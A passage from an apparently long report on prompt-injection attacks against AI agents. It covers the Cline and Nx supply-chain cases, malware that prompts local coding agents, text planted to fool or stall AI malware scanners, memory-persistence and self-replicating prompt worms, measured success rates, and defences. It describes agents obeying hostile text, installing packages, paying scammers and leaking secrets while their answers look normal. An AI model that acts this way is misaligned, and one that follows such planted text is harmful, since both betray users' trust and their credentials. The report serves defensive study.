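|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could start the workflow | Letting only trusted users start it | Removed the workflow |
| Claude could run commands | Giving it only the tools needed for sorting issues | Removed the workflow and ruled out shell access in future automation |
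| The nightly workflow trusted the shared cache | Building releases without the cache | Stopped using the cache in all workflows with publishing credentials |
| Tokens for test releases worked for full releases | Using separate packages and publisher accounts | Listed no such separation among its repairs |
| npm accepted a long-lived token | Accepting only short-lived credentials issued to the release workflow | Made this change after the attack |
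| The exposed token survived its replacement | Testing the old token | Now requires a check of the actual credential |
| Khan's report went unanswered | Monitoring the channels for security reports | Began setting up a formal process with response deadlines |

The simplest remedy would have been to act on Khan's report, which Cline received 27 days before the intruder opened the issue. Once Cline took notice, it removed the workflow in half an hour.

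Removing Claude's shell access would have stopped the issue title from starting an installation, even if Claude had tried to act on it. In tests by Isbarov and colleagues, restricting tools blocked the attacks that used a shell to steal credentials, but it also prevented one of five legitimate tasks. It didn't stop attacks that got a model to approve bad code. Snyk also advises developers not to paste issue titles straight into prompts, but this would have helped less, because a model that sorts bug reports still has to read them.

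Cline had already begun publishing on npm with short-lived credentials, which npm issues to a particular workflow. But as Plate points out, it had apparently left the older method switched on, so the stolen token still worked. Turning that method off would have made the token useless on 17 February. Cline would still have needed to secure the cache, because an attacker whose code runs inside the release workflow may be able to use the workflow's short-lived credentials.

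Users could also have protected themselves. Earlier releases carried a signed record of the workflow that built them, but 2.3.0 did not. Plate recommends checking for such records but thinks people can do this by hand only for the packages they choose themselves, a small fraction of what npm downloads. Waiting to install new versions is easier. Likhith describes a StepSecurity check that holds them back for two days by default, and Cline had replaced 2.3.0 within eight hours.

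## Chains that run in another order or stay inside the model

The Cline attack followed the usual order of a two-stage attack, from hostile text to conventional code. The code can also come first, when malware already on a computer gives instructions to an agent installed there. Some malware carries text meant for the models that security companies use to examine suspicious files. In other attacks, the later steps are also prompts, so no hostile program runs.

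### Malware that uses the victim's own agent

On 26 August 2025, attackers published altered versions of several packages belonging to Nx, a set of software build tools installed about 6 million times a week. According to the project's account, Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the attackers proposed a change to Nx's code on GitHub and put shell commands in the title. A workflow that checked titles ran the commands, which gave the attackers a GitHub token with permission to change the project. They used it to run Nx's publishing workflow with their own script and steal the npm publishing token.

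The likely route into Cline also began with a title that any stranger could write. In the Nx attack, however, the shell executed the title directly and no language model read it, so that step was ordinary code injection.

The altered packages stayed on npm for four hours and contained an install script that searched for secrets. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the script took environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens directly. It also checked for three command-line agents, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with the usual permission checks switched off and prompted it to list files that might be worth stealing. The malware then uploaded what it gathered to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

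The conventional part of the theft worked much better than the part that used a model. More than 1,700 users had secrets leaked, including at least one GitHub token each, and the attackers later used stolen tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public. The agents yielded data in fewer than a quarter of the cases Wiz examined. About half of the victims had one of the agents installed, and some of those agents weren't set up properly. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and almost a quarter of Gemini's attempts failed because Gemini could only work in the current project's folder. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. The sample contained over 20,000 uploaded files but fewer than 100 unique valid secrets.

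The attackers rewrote the prompt during the attack. In *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, McCarty (2025) found at least four versions in packages published within about two hours, and ran them on a Mac in an isolated environment.

| What the prompt described | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| A search for cryptocurrency wallets and keys | Refused every time | Worked every time, listing 37,810 files in one run |
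| An authorised security test | Listed 181,071 files | Listed nothing in one run and about 408,000 files in another |
| An ordinary file search | Worked in 2 of 10 attempts | Failed every time |
| An ordinary file search that left out source code | Listed 89 files | Found no files in the first run |

The large totals overstate the danger because the prompt about a security test covered almost any plain text file. The results also differ from what happened to real victims. Wiz links the mention of security testing to refusals, but in McCarty's test Claude accepted the prompt that mentioned it and refused the one about wallets. With so few runs on one machine, the table mainly shows that the method was unpredictable.

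An attacker might find it useful for malware to call a language model. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* relates this to "living off the land", which means abusing trusted tools already on a computer. Wiz suggests that using a model makes malware more flexible and might help it avoid detection, but also gives it more ways to fail. The Nx malware relied on models run by outside companies, and their safety training hindered it, whereas the prototype worm built by Guan and colleagues carried its own model.

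The Nx attack doesn't fit the definition of a two-stage attack, because the malware was running before any model became involved. The agent was hardly a confused deputy either, since it normally ran under the same account as the install script and could open only files that the script could also open. The attackers used the agent to choose files. They didn't need to hide instructions in a document, because the malware could start the agent and prompt it as a user would. Without the agents, the attackers would still have obtained most of what they stole.

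Malware can also prepare a two-stage attack on someone else. StepSecurity analysed Hades, a credential stealer that attackers put into Python packages in June 2026. On a victim's machine, Hades looked for the configuration files of 14 AI tools and added prompts or automatic commands that would run the malware again. If a colleague copies a project with one of these planted prompts and opens it with a coding agent that follows the prompt and runs the malware, the colleague is the victim of a two-stage attack in the usual order.

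An attacker can use a coding tool's configuration files to run commands without misleading a model. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* describes an attack on 5 June 2026 in which someone used a contributor's compromised account to add four configuration files to a Microsoft project. The files for Claude Code, Gemini and the code editor VS Code ran a command when a programmer opened the project or started a session. Only the file for Cursor contained instructions for a model. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in response.

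### Text that seeks a clean verdict

Security companies increasingly use language models to explain what suspicious programs do. The model has to read material from the attacker, which may include text addressed to the model.

In early June 2025, someone anonymously uploaded a program of this kind to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the program's author had named it Skynet. The program contained an instruction for a model to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and report that it had found no malware. The researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the instruction; both continued the analysis. Check Point's *AI Evasion* adds that the company's AI analysis system flagged the program as malicious and identified the attempted injection.

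The program seemed unfinished. It printed the data it had collected to the screen instead of sending it to anyone, and set up resources it never used. Check Point Research thought it might be an experiment or a separate component of something larger, but still described it as the first documented malware with a prompt injection meant to evade AI detection.

A false story probably works better than a direct order for getting a wrong verdict from a model. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that a story presenting malware as a legitimate security product changed most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's "malicious" verdicts to "benign", while explicit orders changed none.

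### Text that provokes a refusal

Attackers published the Hades packages a year after the Skynet sample appeared. The packages were on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, and many targeted people working in bioinformatics or AI. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes a JavaScript file that stole credentials. The file began with a long comment containing fake system instructions and material likely to trigger a model's safety rules. According to SC Media, this material included requests for help with biological and nuclear weapons.

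JavaScript interpreters skip comments, so the text did not affect how the malware ran. But a scanner might pass the beginning of the file to a model without marking it as untrusted. Socket thought the model might then refuse to continue, become confused or reach a verdict before it got to the malware.

StepSecurity instead read the text as an instruction to ignore the code below it and classify the package as clean, and Zscaler repeats this account. Socket's explanation better explains the weapons material, which would add little to a request for a clean verdict. The attackers may have wanted either result. Zscaler also lists fingerprints for two versions of the file, so the companies may not have examined the same text.

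None of these accounts shows the Hades text defeating a particular scanner. The closest test used an npm package from Shai-Hulud, the wider malware family that includes Hades. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) reports that this package opened with text resembling classified documents about weapon systems. Cohen, who works for the security company JFrog, gave the same file to several models through chatbots, programming interfaces, a coding agent and software running on a local machine.

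Claude's safety filter blocked the analysis in every setup. Gemini's filter blocked it when Cohen used the API, but Gemini's chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the injected text and the hidden program. In the blocked cases, the model had begun to point out the suspicious code when a separate safety filter replaced its answer with a refusal.

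Weapons text doesn't always have this effect. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 interpreted deliberately obscured code. Comments and other inactive text, some of it related to weapons, had no effect in any of seven tests, and the model identified the text as dead code or prompt injection. But the model refused in all three tests where readable code contained functions that worked like malware. The task and wording differed from Cohen's, and the safety filters may have differed too. Cohen expects results to change as companies adjust their filters.

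A refusal helps the attacker only if the scanning system treats it as a pass. Cohen and Zscaler recommend further examination of files that cause a refusal. If a company does this, text designed to cause a refusal could draw more attention to the malware.

### Why conventional scanners still worked

Socket notes that the Hades text did not defeat conventional detection. A scanner could still match known patterns in the code, look for the unusually random data that encryption produces, or observe what the program did when it ran. These methods don't involve following English instructions, so a comment about weapons has no special effect on them.

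Cohen lists several warning signs in the related npm package that can be detected without a model. The package was supposed to contain only type definitions, which describe data to a programming tool, but it had a script that ran during installation. It also decoded and executed a large block of hidden code, and it depended on Bun, a program for running JavaScript that had no obvious use in such a package. The injected text was also a warning sign, because ordinary software has little reason to carry a message for a malware analyst's model.

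Text aimed at a scanner fits the definition of a two-stage attack only loosely. It may remove a check that would have stopped the malware, but something else still has to run the malware. It fits best if a company automatically approves every package that its AI scanner doesn't flag, because misleading the scanner then gets the package approved. If a programmer installs the package straight from PyPI, the malware runs regardless of the results of a scan elsewhere, and the text can only delay its discovery.

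The Skynet text was meant only to produce a false verdict, but similar text could pose a greater risk to a malware analyst's own computer. Check Point Research notes that some analysts connect models to their tools and even let the models run shell commands. Text inside a malware sample might then get the model to run the sample or download something else. This would be an ordinary two-stage attack with the analyst as the victim.

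### Prompts that persist

An attack can also continue after the first injection without any hostile program. Brodt and colleagues include persistence in their seven-stage promptware model, and they distinguish between instructions in documents that an application retrieves and instructions in its saved memory.

Suppose a company's assistant searches shared files whenever an employee asks a question. An attacker's document about travel expenses could sit unnoticed for months, then enter the model's context when someone asks how to claim for a hotel. If the next question is about something else, the application may leave the document out. The attacker can make retrieval more likely by covering subjects that employees often ask about.

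In August 2024, researchers demonstrated this kind of persistence on Slack's AI assistant by using a message in a public channel to extract information from private ones. In GeminiJack, a later attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise, the attacker only had to share a document or a calendar invitation, and the victim didn't have to click anything.

Saved memory, a feature of both ChatGPT and Gemini, gives the attacker more reliable access. In the SpAIware attack of September 2024, a web page that ChatGPT visited led it to save hostile instructions in its memory, which then made it send data from later conversations to the attacker. The attack later also worked on the coding assistant Windsurf.

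Brodt and colleagues write that saved memory guarantees reactivation, while retrieval makes it only probable. The guarantee is only that the text will return to the context. A model may still refuse to follow it in a particular conversation, and an update could make refusal more likely.

The same survey also describes hostile text that produces a conditional instruction, such as one to act when the user next says "thank you". The harmful action then follows the user's own message, which could make its real cause harder to find.

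### Remote direction through fetched text

A saved instruction normally has the same goal each time the model reads it. In October 2024, an attack called ChatGPT ZombAI removed this limit. Brodt and colleagues describe it as the first to control a misled application remotely through prompts alone. It worked as follows:

1. ChatGPT visited a web page containing an injection.
2. The injection led it to save an instruction in its long-term memory.
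3. In later conversations, this instruction led it to fetch the text of issues on GitHub.
4. The attacker edited those issues to change what ChatGPT did next.

The name resembles that of Rehberger's attack on Claude Computer Use, but the two attacks worked differently. Claude installed a conventional implant, which then ran without the model. In the ChatGPT attack, the model took the implant's place and had to read and follow each new instruction. Deleting the saved memory or stopping ChatGPT from fetching outside text would therefore have cut the attacker off.

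Hades also received commands through GitHub, but as a conventional program it was more dependable than the ChatGPT attack, which required ChatGPT to be in use and depended on a model's response to ordinary text. StepSecurity found that Hades installed a background service that searched GitHub once an hour for a particular word in the descriptions of code changes. When the service found a command, it checked the attacker's cryptographic signature before downloading and running a script, so a stranger couldn't take control by posting a false command.

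### Morris II and prompts that copy themselves

Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in March 2024, spread between AI email assistants by copying a prompt. It is named after the Morris worm of 1988, which disrupted much of the early internet by copying a program from computer to computer. The assistants used retrieval-augmented generation to draw on stored emails when writing new ones. Brodt and colleagues describe four steps in each cycle of the worm's spread.

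1. An email containing the hostile prompt arrived, and the application stored it with the user's other messages.
2. The assistant later retrieved the email, which put the prompt into the model's context. Role-play wording served as a jailbreak.
3. The model followed the prompt's instructions, which could make it disclose private data or produce spam, and included a copy of the prompt in its output.
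4. The assistant sent this output in an email, and the recipient's application stored it, which began the cycle again.

In the demonstration, the worm stole data, sent spam and replicated itself. Brodt and colleagues count it as the first attack to cover five of their seven stages. The attacker had no remote control over it, so they couldn't change the prompt once it had begun to spread. The researchers showed only that such a worm was possible and didn't report an outbreak among the public.

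Whether a prompt of this kind would spread widely depends on how many new assistants each compromised assistant misleads. Let k be the number of emails it sends with the prompt inside, a the share of recipients who use a vulnerable assistant, and q the probability that such an assistant retrieves the prompt, follows it and passes on a working copy. The average number of new victims is:

R = k × a × q

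Suppose an assistant sends 50 such emails and a fifth of the recipients use a vulnerable assistant. If q is 5%, R is 0.5, so each round of infections is on average half the size of the last and the worm dies out. If q is 20%, R is 2, and one compromised assistant leads to an average of 1,024 new ones in the tenth round. These values are illustrative, and growth would slow as the worm ran out of new assistants to reach. But they show why a defence could end an outbreak by stopping most copies rather than all of them.

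An attacker may find it hard to keep q high. A conventional worm can copy its file exactly, while a self-replicating prompt relies on a model to reproduce its wording. If the model shortens or rewrites the prompt, the next assistant may ignore it. A stored email also has no effect unless a later task leads the assistant to retrieve it.

Later demonstrations reduced some of these limits. In October 2024, Prompt Infection spread between agents in the same system after one of them read a hostile web page, PDF or email. The agents passed their output to one another, so the prompt could spread without a person sending another email. ZombieAgent, one of the more recent attacks in the survey by Brodt and colleagues, combined self-replication with saved memory. Its instructions could return in every conversation, even if no search retrieved them.

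Another demonstration, APwT, added reconnaissance in August 2024. Its prompt led the model to examine what the application contained and choose its next actions based on what it found. An attacker could therefore write one prompt for several applications without first knowing which tools each one had. The demonstration began with a direct injection, so it didn't show that a stranger could get the prompt into someone else's application.

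Morris II only partly fits the definition of a two-stage attack because its hand-over doesn't lead to conventional code. When a misled assistant sends an email, its output becomes an action, but this action only delivers the prompt to another model. The attack is better described as a series of first stages, each of which can do harm by leaking data. It could become an ordinary two-stage attack if the prompt reached an agent with permission to run commands and led it to install a password stealer.

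## What tests and real attacks show

Researchers have repeatedly misled models into running malware, leaking data and passing hostile prompts to other assistants. It is harder to establish how often this happens outside tests. Hostile text on a web page shows only that someone tried an attack, possibly as a joke. A test can show that a particular model follows such text under the tester's conditions. To confirm harm, investigators need evidence that a misled model caused someone a loss.

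### The promptware survey

Brodt and colleagues analysed 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and recorded which of their seven promptware stages each one included.

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 |

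By these figures, 22 cases had four or more stages. The paper gives the number as at least 21 in its abstract and at least 15 in its introduction, but counting the cases in its main table also gives 22. Fifteen of them date from 2025 or January 2026, which may explain the introduction's figure.

The attacks in the survey became longer, from an average of 2.7 stages in 2023 to 3.8 in 2024 and 4.0 in the last period. Most of the increase came in 2024, but the 2023 average is based on only three cases. The change since 2024 is small enough to be due to chance. If two more of the 2024 cases had included a fourth stage, that year would have had a larger share of long attacks than the period after it.

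The targets changed more clearly. None of the cases from 2023 or 2024 is classed as an attack on a coding assistant, but seven of the 21 later ones are. Brodt and colleagues link this to the assistants' ability to run code and access credentials.

The number of stages depends partly on how one classifies an attack. Privilege escalation is supposed to involve overcoming a refusal, but for GeminiJack and two attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the survey lists under this stage something the product did automatically, such as retrieving documents or calling a tool. Without those three entries, the number of cases with four or more stages would fall from 22 to 19.

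An attack with more stages doesn't necessarily do more harm. Rehberger's attacks on Claude Computer Use and Devin each gave him control of the machine, but they count as only three stages each because his conventional implant carried out the remaining steps. Only five of the 36 cases list running the attacker's code as the outcome, and data theft was more common.

### Why prominent cases can't give a rate

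Brodt and colleagues call their 36 cases "prominent" but give no rule for choosing them. Most are demonstrations by researchers or security companies, who tend to publish attacks that worked, so failed attempts are probably missing from the survey. We can't calculate a success rate from these cases because we don't know the total number of attempts.

Part of the trend could also come from which attacks get published. By 2025, another simple injection was no longer novel, but one that spread or survived between sessions was still worth a paper. The survey also counts each case once, whether it affected a single test account or thousands of users.

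In November 2024, a player in a public game called Freysa talked an AI agent into handing over about $47,000 in cryptocurrency. Players paid to try to win that money, and the winning message was attempt number 482. Brodt and colleagues describe the case as the first real-world financial impact of promptware. The attack did work on a live system, but it took money that had been offered as a prize.

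### Injections on public web pages

Searches of web archives give a better idea of how common attempts are. Khodayari and colleagues revised their survey in November 2026, but most of its pages come from an archive made in October 2025. More than half of the injections they found (8,469) tried to make an AI system produce rubbish such as random numbers. Another 157 contained commands, for example to delete files or database tables, and 13 sought secrets or a system prompt. Together, these last two groups made up about 1% of the injections.

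Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the injections. The researchers found copies from a year earlier for some of the affected pages, and about two-thirds of those copies already contained an injection.

The survey probably misses many of the more effective attacks. It searched for known phrases, so it could overlook an injection in another language or one disguised as ordinary content, like those that misled GPT-5 in the tests by Hofer and colleagues. A hostile site can also show an injection only to AI agents and send harmless pages to everyone else, including the archive's crawler. The researchers therefore treat their figures as a lower limit.

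Google found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gives no absolute numbers for that category, so the increase might represent only a few pages. It saw little sign that attackers had adopted the more advanced techniques researchers published in 2025, though it expected attacks to grow in scale and sophistication. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, describes cases the security company observed in internet traffic. Khodayari and colleagues point out that neither company estimates how common injections are on the web as a whole.

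The intent behind an individual injection can be hard to judge. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published in April 2026, describes ten injections that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites. One directed agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Another contained a command to delete files from what may have been a backup folder, and a third steered agents towards a payment link for donations.

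Several of the others look like pranks or protests against scrapers. One was an instruction to write a poem about corn, another was to include the word "cows" in every summary, and a third was labeled "AI funnies". An apparent attempt to steal a secret key also included an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the term for a puzzle's answer in hacking contests.

Sewani calls the PayPal text a weaponised payload intended for immediate use, but does not report that any agent obeyed it or made a payment. All ten examples show only attempts. Sewani also sees repeated wording across sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found far more repetition but say their data does not show coordination, and people copy jokes as readily as attacks. Forcepoint sells protection against such pages, so it has a reason to present them as serious threats.

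### Zscaler's payment lures

The attempt that Zscaler reported in July 2026 was more clearly criminal. Scammers built a site that looked like documentation for a Python library and filled it with search terms so that programmers and their agents would find it. In hidden text, they told agents that buying a $3 developer licence would fix an error. They offered human visitors the same fake licence, so the site was also a conventional scam. Zscaler linked it to ten GitHub repositories that promoted similar sites.

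To test the lure, Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it in a sandbox without real money. The agent paid with four of the 26 models tested (15%): Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That percentage depends on which models Zscaler chose, so it is not an estimate of the share of agents visiting the site that will pay.

The test agent had no spending limit, but a limit might not have helped. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the scammers may have kept the price between $1 and $5 to stay within users' limits.

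Nobody has shown that an agent outside the sandbox paid the scammers. Their cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler suggests they may have used it in earlier attacks. Zscaler, which sells security products, still describes its sandbox results as "measurable real-world impact".

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a public database of AI incidents, which includes an entry on this case, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026). According to the entry's AI-generated summary, the campaigns resulted in financial losses. Zscaler had not found any, so a victim count based on the database would include an unconfirmed loss.

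Zscaler also tested a fake version of DeBank, a site that tracks cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text instructed models to treat the fake as the official site. None of the 26 models did so when they also had the real site for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when given other web sources alongside it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the fake when given no other source. An injection that works in a test with one document may therefore fail against an agent that checks several.

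### Hostile files on programmers' machines

A case reported in October 2026 came closer to a complete two-stage attack. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the security company Forever Security found an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file looked like engineering notes but contained instructions for coding agents to install a malicious npm package and send out session tokens, which keep a user logged in. Attackers had made the package two years earlier for a different campaign, and it had gone unnoticed since.

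The file's presence on the computer confirms that someone attempted the attack. Forever Security then reproduced the attack in a test with two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code. There is weaker evidence that the original attack caused harm. TechRadar reports that the company stopped it before it could do any meaningful damage, but it is unclear how far the customer's own agent had gone.

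The researchers do not know how the file reached the computer, but they assume that the browser saved it automatically from a compromised website. An agent would still have had to read the file, for example because someone started the agent in the Downloads folder. A website may be able to plant such files on many computers, but the need for an agent to read them would reduce the number of successful attacks.

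Attackers have also reached programmers through agent skills. Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, from August 2026, describes malicious skills that made victims' agents run a credential stealer. The stealer, which was conventional code, searched more than 100 locations for cloud credentials, package-publishing tokens and other secrets, then sent what it found to an outside server. Zenity's description suggests that the attackers actually stole secrets. Zenity and Forever Security both sell security services, so they have a commercial interest in such findings.

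### Unclaimed names in llms.txt files

An experiment in 2026 tested AI agents on real company machines. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, which gives AI agents a short guide to the site or its software, often with installation commands. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) recounts how researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 domains and found 8,265 of these files. The domains belonged to defence contractors, large technology companies and members of the Fortune 500 list of the biggest American companies. In 120 of the files, each on a different site, the text pointed to a software package or domain name that nobody had registered.

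The researchers registered a handful of the unclaimed names and published packages under them. The packages did no damage but contacted the researchers' server when they ran. A machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server within an hour, and a few dozen more responses followed from other large companies and startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, and these included coding agents such as Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

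Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* identifies the startup as Pandex and reports that the first response came after four minutes. Its figure of 8,565 files differs from the other account's, perhaps because one of them contains a typo. It also counts 237 bad references, which is compatible with 120 affected files because one file can contain several.

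The agents followed the companies' own documentation, which named a package that did not exist. No one had written a hostile instruction, so the experiment is weak evidence of how easily an injection misleads a model. But it shows that a coding agent at a large company may install a stranger's package without anyone stopping it in time. A two-stage attack needs this step to move from manipulating the model to running malware.

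About 2% of the scanned domains had such a file. The experiment can't show what share of agents would install the packages, because nobody knows how many read the files and did nothing. The experiment caused no harm, but Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers found one case of someone already using the same method to distribute real malware. Pandex may also have something to sell, since one of its researchers, Alon Hertz, says existing safeguards do not cover the problem.

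### Success rates in tests

Controlled tests can measure a success rate because testers know how many attempts were made. The largest is a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, in scenarios where agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. An attack succeeded only if it caused a harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts.

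Every model failed sometimes. Attacks on the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded about once in every 200 attempts. This rate counts each attempt separately, including early drafts that a participant later improved. It would deter an attacker who can send only one email, but not one who can keep trying automatically.

The security company Gray Swan runs the competition with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Repeating the contest matters because models change and a fixed set of attacks soon goes out of date.

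Other tests used very different conditions. *INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, gave undefended agents 40 tasks and used both a language model and fixed rules to judge whether each attack worked. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (November 2026) reports on injections in artificial documents that five models used to produce compliance paperwork. Gibney's test for Forcepoint, reported in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, used a single email summariser with no protection. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 injections from real web pages and had 13 models summarise the pages.

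| Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| *INFUSE* | 19.6% according to the model judge, 15.4% according to the rules |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | 10.7% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 89.7% (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Gibney | 100% |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 0.6% (closed commercial models) to 4.2% (small open models) |

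Within a single test, the choice of model makes the largest visible difference to how often attacks work. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, the same kinds of attack worked about eight times as often on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as on Claude Sonnet 5. A model's average can also hide a weakness to particular kinds of attack. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 worked 10.7% of the time on average, but direct orders to override instructions never worked and attempts to extract data worked 2% of the time, so other kinds of attack must have worked much more often.

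Results also depend on how success is judged. In *INFUSE*, the model judge counted about a quarter more successes than the fixed rules did. Gibney set the criteria for success in advance, which prevents a tester from relabelling failures afterwards. However, a perfect score against one unprotected summariser is weak evidence about other products.

The injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected from real pages had some of the lowest success rates. This suggests that most of the hostile text now on the web is weaker than what a skilled attacker could write. The test involved only summaries, so it doesn't show whether a misled model would have taken a harmful action.

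Some of the low rates in that test also reflect the models' failure to summarize the page. When they received a page's full HTML code, they produced no usable summary in about 20% of trials, mostly because the page was too long for them. A model that fails in this way can't follow an injection either. But a shorter format that preserved the page's structure caused few failures, and injections succeeded at the same 1.1% rate as with HTML, so the structure itself does seem to help.

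The closed commercial models flagged the injection in about 25% of trials, and the small models did so in about 5%. In six trials, a model identified the hostile instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

### The search for confirmed victims

Few public cases have a real victim, a misled model and good evidence that connects them. After the Cline incident, investigators recovered the hostile issue title but published no log of Claude obeying it. In the AMOS Stealer case, the malware took a victim's data, but accounts differ on how the coding agent came to run it. Field Effect linked the download site to fake guides that deceive people. FixVibeCode's *The Agent Did What You Told It Not To* instead attributes the attack to instructions in a code repository, which would make it a prompt injection. Field Effect's account deserves more weight because the company detected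 the attack.

Brodt and colleagues cite the theft of about 55 ether, a cryptocurrency, from a trading agent called AIXBT as an example of financial harm from promptware. But according to the title of one of their sources, the thief had gained unauthorised access to the agent's dashboard. Someone who controls the dashboard may not need to mislead the model.

There may be many more victims than the few confirmed so far, because companies often have little reason to publicise a breach and a misled agent's commands can look like its normal work. In all 8,648 of the competition's successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked normal, so a user who read only that answer would have had no reason to check the logs.

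## Defences that aim to stop the model obeying

A two-stage attack fails at the start if the model ignores the attacker's text. Developers try to make the model ignore it by marking outside content, reminding the model of the user's request, filtering what the model reads or changing how they train it. All of these lower p, the chance that one exposure misleads the model in the earlier calculation. None has reliably reduced p to zero against an attacker who keeps revising the text.

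### Marking outside content as data

Spotlighting alters untrusted text to make its origin more obvious to the model. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. Delimiting puts markers before and after the text. Marking repeats a signal throughout it, for example by replacing the spaces with a special word. Encoding converts the text into another notation, which the model decodes as it reads. The system prompt explains the change and tells the model to treat the altered text only as data.

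Delimiting is the easiest to get around, because an attacker who knows the markers can write a false end marker and continue as if the untrusted text were over. Marking avoids this weakness because the marker runs through all of the untrusted text, including anything after a false end marker. Encoding separates trusted and untrusted text most clearly, but a weaker model may make mistakes when decoding.

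Google tested a form of marking on emails. Its application inserted a special token after every eight characters of the sender's name, the subject and the body, all of which an attacker can control. The word "instructions" could then reach the model as "instruct" and "ions" with a token in between. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method worked mainly by breaking up the phrases that trigger an injection, and that the model could still summarise the emails about as well as before. The researchers expected it to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

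Spotlighting is easy to add because it needs no new model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses it alongside its Prompt Shields product. But the altered text can make a model less useful. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how many ordinary tasks agents completed in AgentDojo, the simulated office environment that Hofer and colleagues also used. With spotlighting, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about as many tasks as before, but Llama 3.3 70B's completion rate fell from 57% to 39%.

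### Repeating the user's request

A long document can come between the user's request and the model's choice of its next action. Prompt sandwiching repeats the request after the outside content, so that the model is less likely to drift from the task. This uses only a few extra tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 73% of its tasks with sandwiching and 74% without it.

The reminder helps most when the injection tries to replace the user's task. It does little when the injection presents the attacker's action as a step in that task, because repeating the request gives the agent no reason to skip the step. A false calendar requirement misled GPT-5 in this way in tests by Hofer and colleagues, and Nasr and colleagues found that injections of this kind could get past prompt sandwiching.

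### Filtering inputs with a classifier

A classifier can check outside text before it reaches the main model and estimate how likely the text is to contain an injection. The application blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. The classifier is often a small language model trained on harmless text and known attacks, and a company can add or update one without changing the main model.

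A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. False alarms are a serious problem because injections are rare on the open web. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages would block about 1,000 of them for each hostile page it caught.

The tests by Nasr and colleagues show the same trade-off. Gemini 2.5 Pro's task completion rate fell from 74% to 39% with either the Protect AI detector or another called PIGuard. With a third detector, PromptGuard, it fell only to 72%, but the success rate of a standard attack fell only from 30% to 26%.

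Some hostile text is hard to identify from its wording alone. For example, a note saying that company policy requires staff to delete a temporary file could be genuine or an attack, and the classifier would need to know the company's policy to tell which.

A defence called MELON instead compares the agent's behaviour across two runs, one with the user's request and one with a neutral request to summarise the material the agent has read. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the material. The second run takes extra computation, and MELON reduced Gemini's completed tasks to 58%.

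### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source. They create examples in which the system prompt, the user's message and a retrieved document contain conflicting instructions, then train the model to follow the highest-ranked source. The system prompt normally ranks first, then the user, then the document. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, credit Wallace and colleagues with formalising this "instruction hierarchy" in 2024. A related method is to insert commands into a task's data and train the model to complete the task as if the commands were absent.

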